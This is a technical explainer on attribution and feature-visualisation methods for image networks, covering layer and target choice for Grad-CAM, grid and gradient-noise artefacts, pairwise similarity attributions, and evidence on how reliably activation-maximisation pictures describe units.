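A layer can account for the whole output only if every path from input to output passes through it. In a ResNet, the output of each residual block meets this condition because the skip connection and the residual branch have merged there, but the last convolution inside the block does not, because the skip connection bypasses it. Suppose a channel has a Grad-CAM weight of 2 and, at one position, the skip connection supplies 3 and the convolution supplies −1. The channel adds 2 · (3 − 1) = 4 to a map computed after the merge. It adds −2 to a map computed at the convolution, and Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets that position to zero unless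 other channels make the total positive. The usual advice to apply Grad-CAM at "the last convolutional layer" is therefore ambiguous for a ResNet, and the output of the last block is the safer choice.

Selvaraju and colleagues tried Grad-CAM at different depths of ResNet-200, a 200-layer classifier trained on ImageNet. Its residual blocks are grouped by resolution, with downsampling layers between the groups. On a picture of a cat and a dog, maps from the last group located each animal correctly, but maps from earlier groups did not. The maps changed little between most neighbouring layers but much more across a downsampling layer. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 behaved similarly, as did VGG-16 and AlexNet. The last two have no skip connections, so branching is probably not the main cause of these differences between layers.

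A more likely cause is that Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight. A single weight works for a late channel that responds only to cats' faces, but not for an early one that responds to edges everywhere. Suppose an edge channel has an activation of 5 on both the cat and the dog, and the gradients of the "cat" logit at those two positions are 0.4 and −0.2. The average gradient is 0.1, so the map shows 0.5 on both animals. Multiplying activation by gradient at each position would give 2 on the cat and −1 on the dog.

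Methods that keep a separate attribution for each position can therefore use earlier layers. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) computed DeepLift, integrated gradients and plain gradients at hidden layers and gave each map an insertion score (higher is better) and a deletion score (lower is better). On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.684 for insertion and 0.147 for deletion. The best hidden-layer DeepLift scores were 0.706 for insertion, from the third of the network's four stages, and 0.044 for deletion, from the first. Picking the best layer after seeing the scores somewhat overstates how well the hidden layers perform.

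In a U-Net, the links from encoder to decoder bypass the bottleneck, the coarsest layer, so a map computed at the bottleneck covers only the coarse path. The last decoder layers lie on every path but are so close to the output that a map computed there may add nothing to the prediction. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026) encountered this problem in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, which uses a U-Net to find the tips of fatigue cracks in metal from measurements of how the surface moves under load. Class activation mapping (CAM), the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM, was uninformative in the final decoder layers, which they attributed to sparse activations and features that varied too little. They instead averaged the maps from several blocks in the encoder and bottleneck.

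Their maps still varied with the block, the target and the version of CAM. They suspect that the links between encoder and decoder spread the relevant features across the network. On their one trained network, the gradient-based versions did better than the gradient-free ones in tests that obscured or restored parts of the input. Score-CAM did particularly badly, although it had nearly matched Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 in the tests by Otsuki and colleagues. The ranking of methods on a classifier evidently does not reliably predict their ranking on a U-Net.

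Averaging avoids relying on one block, but it can hide differences between blocks. If one block's map highlights the crack's path and another's highlights the metal ahead of its tip, the average highlights both without showing which block used which region. The separate maps are therefore worth looking at first. Herdt and colleagues did this for a U-Net that outlines tumours in tissue scans. The map from the last encoder layer highlighted the whole tumour, which the prediction already showed. The first encoder stage highlighted individual cell nuclei, and the next two highlighted structures formed by the nuclei.

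Alishiri and Arzani (2026), in *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data*, saw a similar progression in a U-Net that predicts the stress on the wall of a brain aneurysm from blood speed. For an input of 36 × 36 values, the Grad-CAM maps shrank from 18 × 18 cells at the first encoder stage to 2 × 2 at the fourth. The first-stage maps followed sharp changes in blood speed, while the fourth-stage maps showed only large regions. An occlusion test agreed with the first-stage maps about which part of the input mattered most, but it hid a quarter of the input at a time, so it could not show whether the sharp changes mattered or merely activated edge-detecting channels.

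### The grid left by downsampling

Maps from hidden layers often contain a regular grid that has nothing to do with the photograph. It comes from convolutions with stride 2, which halve the resolution by computing an output only at every second row and column. The extreme case is a 1 × 1 convolution with stride 2, which ResNets use on skip connections to match the size of a residual branch that downsamples. With one channel and a weight w, it computes

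y(i, j) = w · x(2i, 2j)

Only activations in even rows and even columns, counting from zero, appear in this equation. The chain rule gives

∂S/∂x(2i, 2j) = w · ∂S/∂y(i, j)

and zero everywhere else. One activation in four receives a gradient through the skip connection. Using more channels adds more terms to the gradient at those positions but doesn't extend it to any others.

The residual branch fills the gaps, but unevenly. If it downsamples with a 3 × 3 convolution centred on the same positions, an activation in an odd row and an odd column lies under four placements of the filter, and one in an even row and an even column lies under only one. With all weights and incoming gradients set to 1, activations away from the border receive:

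| Row and column | Skip connection | 3 × 3 convolution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, even | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Even, odd | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Odd, even | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Odd, odd | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Trained weights differ in size and sign, so the pattern is less regular in practice, but it still tends to repeat every two positions. Further downsampling layers add coarser grids. A path that follows only skip connections through three downsampling blocks reaches one activation in 64.

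Such noise can arise without training. In *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) used gradients to reconstruct a picture from the activations of two ResNet-34 networks with random weights. The ordinary ResNet-34 introduced noise that they attribute to its strided convolutions. The other network, included for comparison, downsampled by bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring values.

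*Smooth Deep Saliency* tests three ways to remove the grid. None of them changes the network's first downsampling layer, because the maps come from deeper layers.

- The bilinear surrogate replaces each strided convolution with two ordinary 3 × 3 convolutions and bilinear downsampling between them. Training fits these new parts to the outputs of the convolution they replace, while the rest of the network stays fixed.
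- Backward averaging makes four copies of the gradient at each strided convolution, shifts them by zero or one position in each direction and averages them. The network's predictions don't change.
- Forward averaging shifts the input of each strided convolution in the same four ways and averages the four outputs. This smooths the gradient but also changes the predictions.

The table compares them with the original networks. Total variation measures how much neighbouring values in a map differ, so a lower figure means a smoother map. The last three rows are for DeepLift maps from hidden layers, and the insertion and deletion figures are averages over the ImageNet networks.

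| | Original | Bilinear surrogate | Backward averaging | Forward averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 accuracy | 73.29% | 73.12% | 73.29% | 53.25% |
| ResNet-50 accuracy | 76.15% | 76.05% | 76.15% | 73.00% |
| Change in total variation | – | −10.5% | −13.9% | −17.2% |
| Change in insertion score (higher is better) | – | +2.1% | +0.8% | −7.0% |
| Change in deletion score (lower is better) | – | +11.8% | +16.2% | +44.2% |

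Smoother maps scored worse. Forward averaging did worst on both tests and lowered ResNet-34's accuracy by 20 percentage points, yet someone choosing between the repairs by eye would probably have picked it because its maps were the smoothest.

Even the two better repairs worsened the deletion score. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network's strided convolutions make it rely more on some pixels than on others, while the surrogate relies on them more evenly. If so, the grid is partly accurate, because the skip connection uses only one activation in four. The grid is misleading only if someone mistakes it for a texture in the photograph.

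Herdt and colleagues recommend trying backward averaging first, because it needs no training, and then training a surrogate if the maps prove useful. A map from the surrogate explains the surrogate, so the surrogate's predictions need checking against the original network's. For ResNet-34, the differences in probability, summed over all classes, averaged 0.10 for the surrogate and 0.96 for forward averaging. A sensible compromise is to look at the smoothed map but run any numerical test on both the smoothed and unsmoothed maps.

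### Noise that grows with depth

Depth creates a less regular kind of noise, which skip connections reduce. In a deep ReLU network without them, the gradient can change almost completely from one input to another. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with untrained networks that take one number and return another. The gradient was computed at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. The gradients of a 50-layer residual network, which has skip connections, kept visibly more structure.

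The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over paths. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all the units along it are active, and nothing otherwise. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that a typical input activates half of the units in each layer, and that a quarter of the units are active for both of two typical inputs. Over L layers, a fraction (1/2)ᴸ of the paths is then active for one input and (1/4)ᴸ for both. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so only the shared ones make the two gradients alike. The correlation is the ratio of the two fractions:

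(1/4)ᴸ / (1/2)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ

A skip connection is always open, so it carries the gradient for both inputs. The gradient's variance doubles at each layer, because the skip connection and the residual branch each contribute 1 to its growth factor. The covariance between the two inputs' gradients grows by a factor of only 3/2, because the residual branch contributes ½ instead of 1. The correlation is therefore multiplied by 3/4 at each layer, rather than by 1/2 as it would be without the skip connection.

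Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's signals to a standard mean and spread, slows the loss much further. So does multiplying the residual branch by a small constant β.

| Network | Correlation after L layers | At 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | 1/2ᴸ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Skip connections, no batch normalisation | (3/4)ᴸ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Skip connections and batch normalisation, β = 1 | roughly 1/√L | 0.1 |
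| Skip connections and batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | roughly 1/(β√L) | 0.7 |

The last two rates are approximations for deep networks, and the value of 0.7 comes from a fuller calculation by Balduzzi and colleagues. Skip connections alone are not enough, since at 100 layers they raise the correlation only from 8 × 10⁻³¹ to 3 × 10⁻¹³, which is still too small to be useful. Combining them with normalisation produces the large improvement. In experiments with convolutional networks on small photographs, gradients kept their structure at 50 layers with skip connections and quickly lost it without them, as the theory predicts.

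These rates apply to untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to lessen as a network learns but don't say by how much, so the formulas can't be used to predict how noisy a map of a trained classifier will be. The formulas do explain why a pixel-level gradient map of a deep network may be speckled even when the code is correct. They also give a reason to compute maps at hidden layers, because L counts only the layers between the chosen point and the output.

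A simple check is to add a little random noise to the photograph and compute the map again. If the network's score hardly changes but the speckles do, the speckles are not stable evidence about the photograph. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the maps of many such noisy copies. The best layer to explain can also depend on how the network was trained. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, the input layer gave the best insertion score for a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial changes, but not for the two ordinary ImageNet networks. This may be because such training makes the gradient steadier.

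### Two inputs that interact

When a network compares two inputs, the map of one depends on the other. Suppose a network scores the similarity of two tile photographs by multiplying matching features and adding the products:

S = x₁x′₁ + x₂x′₂

where feature 1 is the darkness of a crack and feature 2 the darkness of a shadow. The first photograph has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Input times gradient gives it these attributions when the network compares it with two different photographs:

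| Second photograph | Crack in the first | Shadow in the first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x′₁ = 1, x′₂ = 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x′₁ = 3, x′₂ = 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The most important feature in the first photograph has changed, although the photograph and the score are the same. A map of one input therefore cannot be interpreted without a record of the other.

The same applies to visual question answering, where a network receives a picture and a question about it. One of the models that Selvaraju and colleagues examined multiplies a summary of the picture by a summary of the question. For a picture of a fire hydrant and a question about its colour, the Grad-CAM map for the answer "red" marked the red lower part, the map for "yellow" marked the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" marked the whole hydrant. The label on such a map therefore needs to give both the question and the chosen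 answer.

Drawing one map for each photograph still doesn't show which region matched which. Suppose each photograph has two regions, and every region gets an attribution of 3. Each region may have matched the one on the same side of the other photograph, or the one on the opposite side. Both cases would produce the same two maps, so distinguishing between them requires an attribution for each pair of regions, one from each photograph.

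Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced BiLRP for this purpose. It applies to Siamese networks that turn each image into a list of h numbers, called an embedding, and score similarity by the dot product of the two embeddings:

S = Σₘ φₘ(x) · φₘ(x′)

BiLRP uses LRP to explain each embedding value φₘ separately for each image. It then multiplies the attributions and adds them up:

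Rᵢⱼ = Σₘ LRPᵢ(φₘ, x) · LRPⱼ(φₘ, x′)

Rᵢⱼ is the joint attribution for pixel i of the first image and pixel j of the second. It is large when the two pixels support the same embedding values. Eberle and colleagues proved that, in ReLU networks without biases, these attributions add up to the similarity score.

The calculation takes 2h LRP passes, so Eberle and colleagues sometimes add a layer that shortens the embedding. The result is also too large to draw directly, because two photographs of 64 × 64 pixels have almost 17 million pairs of pixels. Summing the attributions over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels reduces this to 4,096 pairs of blocks, and the strongest can be drawn as lines between the photographs.

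Replacing LRP with input times gradient in the same formula gives a simpler method, which Eberle and colleagues call Hessian × Product. They warn that shattered gradients make it noisy. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) extends BiLRP to transformers and notes that its robustness depends on the underlying LRP rules. Errors also multiply. If faulty rules make the attributions of both inputs 1.5 times too large at some position, the pair's attribution is 2.25 times too large. How the rules treat merges therefore matters even more here than in an ordinary map. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) applies BiLRP to learned representations in general, where there may be no class logit to explain.

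Integrated gradients has a pairwise version too. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) requires a reference input r whose similarity to every other input is zero. The method starts from the part of the score that depends on both inputs together:

f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, r) + f(r, r)

The last three terms are zero because of how r was chosen, so only the score f(a, b) remains. Averaging the slopes of both embeddings along paths from the reference divides this score exactly among pairs of features. In one example, two sentences had a similarity of 0.82, and the attributions computed with 500 steps added up to a total that differed from it by about 0.001. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that BiLRP has much the same form, a product of two matrices, but computes each matrix differently.

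Most existing networks have no input with exactly zero similarity to everything else. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses an approximate version of the method for CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and texts so that it can compare them. Ordinary integrated gradients can explain the effect of the picture if the text is held fixed, but they don't show which word matched which region. The paper's description of them as inapplicable to such models is therefore a little too strong.

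Both pairwise methods depend on the dot product. A network that measures the squared distance between embeddings needs extra terms, because

‖e − e′‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖e′‖² − 2e · e′

Only the last term depends on the pair of inputs. If a network feeds both embeddings through further layers, the formulas don't apply, and the practical option is to compute a map for each input while varying the other.

### One number for a whole segmentation

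Talies and colleagues reduce a segmentation network's many logits to a single number by taking the mean of them all, which they argue keeps the most information. Alishiri and Arzani sum all the output values, which gives the same map except for a constant factor. In the tumour study, Herdt and colleagues explain the most common label other than background, or the background if there is no other label.

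Averaging the output over the whole picture is risky when the target is small. The crack-tip network uses 256 × 256 grids, and its training labels mark each tip with a 5 × 5 pixel square. The tip is then only 25 of the 65,536 outputs, or 0.04% of the average. Suppose one region of the input raises the logit by 10 at each of the 25 tip pixels, while another raises it by only 0.01 at each of the other 65,511. The first adds 250 to the sum and the second adds 655, so the second gets more than twice the attribution, although its effect is far too small to change a pixel's classification from background to crack tip.

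Averaging only over the pixels that the network labelled as crack avoids this. The set of pixels has to stay fixed during the calculation, so that the map explains the logits and not the size of the set. This target can't explain a crack that the network missed. In that case, the logits at the crack's true position are a better target. For a disputed boundary, the logit of a single pixel there may be enough. If an output can be positive or negative, such as a displacement, a sum may also cancel to nearly zero even though the network predicts large values.

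### Choices by architecture

The table lists a reasonable starting point for each architecture. "Class logit" means the logit of the class in question, whether or not the network predicted it.

| Architecture | Layer | Target | Typical artefact | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet classifier | Output of the last block, after the merge; earlier blocks only for methods that keep a gradient for each position | Class logit | Grid in maps from earlier blocks | It repeats every two cells and stays in the same place on every photograph |
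| Deep classifier without skip connections | A late hidden layer | Class logit | Speckle | It moves when the photograph gets a little noise, while the score hardly changes |
| Inception classifier | After the last concatenation | Class logit | Missing evidence, if the map covers only one branch | Regions appear after the concatenation that the branch's map lacks |
| U-Net | Several encoder blocks, viewed separately before any averaging | Mean logit over the predicted region | A copy of the prediction, or a map dominated by the background | The map matches the predicted outline, or changes greatly when the target leaves out the background |
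| Siamese network with a dot product | Pairs of input regions | Similarity score | A single-image map that reflects the other image | The map changes when only the other image does |
| Network for questions about pictures | Last convolutional block of the image branch | Logit of a stated answer | Evidence for one answer that looks like evidence for all | The map changes with the chosen answer |

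## Visualising what a unit responds to and checking the picture

An activation visualisation also needs a target, but the target is a unit inside the network, and often there is no particular photograph to explain. An image made by activation maximisation can look meaningful but be a poor guide to how the unit responds to real photographs.

### Building an image from noise

The procedure starts with an objective, which is the number that the optimisation tries to raise. *Feature Visualization* lists several:

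| Objective | What the picture tends to show |
|---|---|
| Activation of a unit at one position | One pattern in one place |
| Average activation of a channel | A pattern repeated across the image |
| Sum of a layer's squared activations (DeepDream) | Anything to which the layer responds strongly |
| Class logit | Evidence for the class |
| Class probability | Evidence for the class, or a lack of evidence for the others |

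Logits usually give better pictures than probabilities. Once the objective is fixed, the software repeats a short loop:

1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Shift, scale and rotate the image slightly, by random amounts.
3. Run the result through the network and compute the objective, minus any penalties.
4. Backpropagate to the pixels and change each one slightly in the direction that raises the total.
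5. Return to step 2 with new random amounts.

The pictures in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 passes through this loop. Each pass shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

The random transformations suppress the high-frequency noise that otherwise dominates the image. Some of this noise comes from strided convolutions, which also leave a grid in saliency maps. Suppose a layer samples only the even columns of an image. Stripes one pixel wide, bright on even columns and dark on odd ones, activate it as strongly as a uniformly bright patch. If the image shifts by one pixel, the layer samples only the dark stripes, but a uniformly bright patch still looks the same. Early layers have less of this noise because the gradient passes through fewer convolutions. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which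 visualises features inside the image generator Stable Diffusion, obtained clear pictures of early layers even with a basic version of the procedure.

Penalties make the image smoother still. A typical objective, from *SALVE* (2025), subtracts penalties for extreme pixel values and for total variation, TV(x), from the activation a(x):

a(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)

Penalising total variation, the differences between neighbouring pixels, also discourages real edges. A dark line one pixel wide and a dark band ten pixels wide both have two edges, so they incur the same penalty even though the line has a tenth as many dark pixels. The picture of a unit that detects hairline cracks may therefore show something wider than a hairline.

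A single picture may also show only one of several patterns that activate a unit. *Feature Visualization* addresses this by optimising several images together and rewarding differences between them. One unit's first picture suggested that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, which suggested that it responded to fur texture instead. Dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon that resembled dog fur in colour and texture. However, rewarding differences can introduce unrelated details.

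The most realistic pictures come from an image generator trained on real photographs. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt until the picture that Stable Diffusion produces from it activates the chosen unit. But the generator supplies much of the content. If a unit responded only to a dark line, the generator might still draw a whole tile with glaze, grout and shadows. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds that the prompt is a bottleneck, since the picture can contain only what the prompt conveys.

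### Comparing the picture with real photographs

The simplest check is to feed the finished image back into the network and see whether it activates the unit. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) did this for 90 units inside ResNet-50. On average, images made with the method from *Feature Visualization* activated the units less than the 50 most strongly activating photographs did, although the images were meant to maximise activation.

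Strong activation is not enough, because a synthetic image may activate the unit by an unusual route. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, devised a check for this. If a synthetic image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do, in earlier layers as well as at the end. At each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for two images and averaged it over three kinds of pair:

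- s_same: two photographs of the same class
- s_diff: photographs of two different classes
- s_syn: a photograph of a class and a synthetic image for that class

They then rescaled the result so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means no more similar than photographs of different classes:

similarity = (s_syn − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

If the three correlations were 0.40, 0.20 and 0.24, for example, the similarity would be 0.04/0.20 = 0.2.

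Geirhos and colleagues applied the check to Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier also called GoogLeNet. They used the method from *Feature Visualization* to make ten synthetic images for each of ten randomly chosen classes. The similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a synthetic image of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as a photograph of a pizza would. It rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

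Low similarity in the earliest layers might be harmless, since a picture can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. It is less likely to be harmless in the middle layers, where units respond to patterns and parts of objects.

To test whether any unfamiliar image would fail this check, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two baselines with photographs from outside the original dataset, including NINCO, which contains none of the ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, the network still processed two NINCO photographs of the same class much more similarly than it processed synthetic images and ImageNet photographs. The synthetic images may differ more from ordinary photographs than NINCO does, but that wouldn't make them good explanations, because the network would still process them differently from the photographs they are meant to explain.

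Like the randomisation tests for saliency maps, the similarity check can show that a picture is bad, but not that it is good. Suppose every training photograph of a cow shows grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass the check even though the cow has no effect on the unit. Someone with access to a network can also alter it to produce misleading visualisations while hardly changing its behaviour on ordinary photographs.

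### Newer methods and the check

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports a similar validation. Its method starts from a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever activates the chosen unit. The network reportedly processes the resulting images along a natural circuit. This is probably partly because the images began as photographs, so a fair test would focus on the parts that the optimisation changed.

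*VITAL* adjusts an image until the activations in each channel have the same distribution as in a set of 50 real images, rather than maximising activation. The real images are photographs of the class or, for a unit inside the network, the image patches that activate it most. Matching the distribution discourages excessive repetition, which produces too many high activations. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues also weight the activations using layer-wise relevance propagation, so that the picture leaves out backgrounds that merely accompany the pattern. Any mistakes in how relevance propagation divides relevance at merges can therefore affect the picture.

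The table compares class pictures for ResNet-50. The image-and-text model CLIP played no part in making them.

| Images | ResNet-50 gives the intended class | CLIP gives the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Method from *Feature Visualization* | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| *VITAL* | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly | – | 69.1% |

These results show that the new pictures are much easier to recognise, but the main evaluation of *VITAL* does not include the similarity check. Passing this check would also be weaker evidence for *VITAL* than for an ordinary visualisation, because the method directly optimises the image to produce natural activations. An independent check would have to use layers not used in the optimisation.

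Recognisable pictures can also show more than the network uses. For the mushroom class "agaric", *VITAL* produced a whole mushroom when it matched all the activations. When Görgün and colleagues weighted the activations by relevance, the picture concentrated on the cap and the colour of the spores. They describe this as a trade-off between how easily people understand a picture and how faithful it is to the network.

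### Why the extremes do not determine the rest

Even a faithful picture of what activates a unit most gives little information about its weaker responses. Geirhos and colleagues proved this for an idealised version of activation maximisation that finds the exact inputs where a function f is highest and lowest, and its values there, f_max and f_min. They asked how well these inputs and values could predict f at any other input.

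A guess of the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that, without strong further assumptions, no other rule based on the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error at every input.

The proof uses pairs of functions like the two below, which show how two hypothetical units respond to the darkness of a crack, from 0 for invisible to 1 for black. E marks the response of the unit that activates early, L marks the response of the unit that activates late, and an asterisk marks the points where they coincide.

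```
response
1.0 |                E  E  E  E  E  *
0.8 |             E              L
0.6 |          E              L
0.4 |       E              L
0.2 |    E              L
0.0 | *  L  L  L  L  L
    +---------------------------------
      0              0.5            1
             darkness of crack
```

Both units respond least at a darkness of 0 and most at a darkness of 1, so the same two pictures describe both. (Tilting the flat stretches slightly would make each extreme unique.) At a darkness of 0.5, however, one unit is fully active and the other is inactive. Any prediction based on the pictures must be the same for both units, so it will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

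Both functions are piecewise linear, like a unit's response in a ReLU network, and neither decreases as the input increases. Knowing that a unit's response has these properties therefore doesn't help. The table gives the results for other kinds of function.

| What is known about the function | Do the extremes determine its other values? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No |
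| It is piecewise linear, or never decreases | No |
| It is convex | No, though the proved minimum error is a quarter of the range instead of half |
| Its slope has a known limit | No, but a low enough limit can reveal which extreme a value is closer to |
| It is linear in two or more inputs | Not in general |
| It is linear in one input | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

Here "linear" allows for a constant term. Two points determine a straight line when there is one input, but may not be enough when there are two. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. A limit on the slope helps because it rules out sudden changes. In the drawing, the steepest slope is 2. If the slope could not exceed 1, only a straight diagonal line could rise from 0 to 1.

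The theorem concerns the worst case, so it shows that pictures cannot be guaranteed to be reliable, but not that they usually mislead. Training alone does not rule out misleading pictures. Geirhos and colleagues construct training data for which each of the opposing functions is the best possible fit, and they note that the functions are simple enough for a network to learn easily. How often ordinary training produces such functions is an open problem. The theorem can also be extended to dataset examples, since two functions can agree on their five or ten highest peaks and differ elsewhere.

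### How well people can use the pictures

Experiments with people give some idea of how informative the pictures are for trained networks. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict the responses of channels in Inception-V1. Participants saw reference images for a channel and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The other photograph activated it very weakly, and guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were either synthetic, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or photographs from ImageNet.

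| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (10 people): nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment (23 people): nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment: one strongly activating | 64% | 73% |

The synthetic images clearly helped, but photographs helped more. In the first experiment, participants who answered correctly were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Photographs helped more in most layers and most kinds of Inception branch. Experts did no better than other participants, and participants did not do significantly better on channels chosen for their interpretable pictures than on randomly chosen ones. Inexperience and poorly chosen channels are therefore unlikely to explain the difference between synthetic images and photographs.

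The test gives photographs one advantage, because participants had to match the reference images to other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to predict how a network responds to natural images. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know how a classifier will respond to a new photograph, but a good score doesn't show that participants understood why the network responded as it did.

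*Feature Visualization* recommends synthetic images for separating causes from coincidences. But a 2021 follow-up by Zimmermann, Borowski and others, which Geirhos and colleagues quote, found no evidence that these images gave people a better causal understanding than simple alternatives did.

These scores are probably close to the best that people could achieve, because the new photographs came from the extremes of each channel's range. Success above chance doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns guaranteed predictions for every possible function, while Borowski and colleagues tested particular units on this easier question. Photographs that activated a channel moderately would be a harder test, and would show whether people could tell units like E and L apart.

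Simpler units may be easier to understand, as the theorem suggests, but the evidence is mixed. For 84 Inception-V1 units, Geirhos and colleagues started the optimisation from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction. Units whose gradients turned less during the first steps were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The straightness of the whole optimisation path was not related to how easily people could interpret a unit.

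### Exploring with pictures and testing with data

Defenders of activation maximisation don't claim that it is sufficient. *Feature Visualization* says that it will never give "a completely satisfactory understanding" alone and presents it as one building block to combine with others. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using it with dataset examples to explore, but not to confirm a conclusion. Both sides would therefore accept a picture as a source of hypotheses, but they disagree about how well it shows what causes a unit to respond.

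For the tile classifier, a synthetic image of dark lines would suggest that a unit detects cracks. The next step would be to collect photographs that activate the unit to different degrees, including moderately, and check whether cracks account for the differences. Digitally adding a crack to a photograph of an undamaged tile, or removing a shadow from a photograph of a cracked one, would test more directly what causes the activation. Exploring what a unit responds to also depends on varied data, and activation maximisation largely failed on a network trained on the video game CoinRun.

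Choosing photographs from the whole range also avoids a weakness of top-ranked examples. Zhou and colleagues show that when strong activations are rare, the images above a cut-off tend to lie just above it, so a small change in the cut-off can replace many of them. Their alternative is to make each image more likely the more strongly it activates the unit:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βa(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is how common the image is among natural images, β controls how much activation matters, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose 90% of images have an activation of 0, 9% have an activation of 1 and 1% have an activation of 2. If β multiplies an image's weight by ten for each extra unit of activation, the weights of the three groups become 0.9, 0.9 and 1, so they make up about 32%, 32% and 36% of the sample. The sample then has many more strong responses but still includes weaker ones for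 comparison.

Zhou and colleagues proved that this distribution is the closest to natural images among all distributions with the same average activation. They applied it to the vision model DINOv3, using a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to approximate the distribution of natural images. The pictures therefore still depend on what the generator has learned.

### A unit, a branch or the whole merged layer

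In a network that concatenates its branches, each channel belongs to one branch, and visualising the branches separately can be informative because they often specialise. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) examines the branches of Inception-V1. In one early layer, mixed3b, the branch with 5 × 5 filters has only 96 of the 480 units but all 30 that respond to curves and related shapes. If the units were distributed at random, the probability of this would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. In the layer before it, mixed3a, the 5 × 5 branch has 32 of the 256 units, including all nine that distinguish colour from black and white.

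Filter size alone doesn't explain this, since branches with the same filter size specialise in colour in one layer and curves in the next. Voss and colleagues suggest that training reinforces specialisation, because the early part of a branch learns features that its later part can use, and the later part comes to rely on them. Looking at all the units in a small branch can therefore reveal a theme that a single picture would not.

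But a feature may extend beyond its branch. Networks can represent more features than they have units by using combinations of units, which is called superposition. A single unit may therefore respond to unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* describes one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate such mixtures by learning a large dictionary of features and describing each set of activations with only a few of them.

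Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on individual branches, expecting each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. Later experiments showed that features were spread across branches much more than expected. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, therefore trained autoencoders on whole merged layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e. Each autoencoder's dictionary had 16 times as many features as the layer had channels, and the autoencoder used 32 of them to describe the activations at each position.

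The merged layers still showed specialisation:

| Layer and branch | Typical features |
|---|---|
| mixed4a, 5 × 5 | Complex geometric shapes |
| mixed4b and mixed4c, 5 × 5 | Animals in particular poses or positions |
| mixed4d, 5 × 5 | Parts of animals and particular species |
| mixed4d, 1 × 1 | Colours |

For features in mixed4d that detect parts of animals, the 5 × 5 branch typically accounted for 40% to 60% of the representation. Bozoukov takes this as evidence of specialisation, which is reasonable given that the layer has several branches. But about half of each feature is in the other branches, so a picture of the 5 × 5 branch alone would be incomplete.

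Suppose a feature's activation is 0.6A + 0.8B, where A is a channel in the 5 × 5 branch and B is a channel in another branch. An image optimised for A alone might reach A = 10 and B = 0, giving the feature an activation of 6. An image optimised for the whole feature might reach A = 6 and B = 8, giving an activation of 10, and would also show the pattern that B contributes. So it is better to find features in the merged layer first, visualise each as a combination of channels, and then work out which branches carry it.

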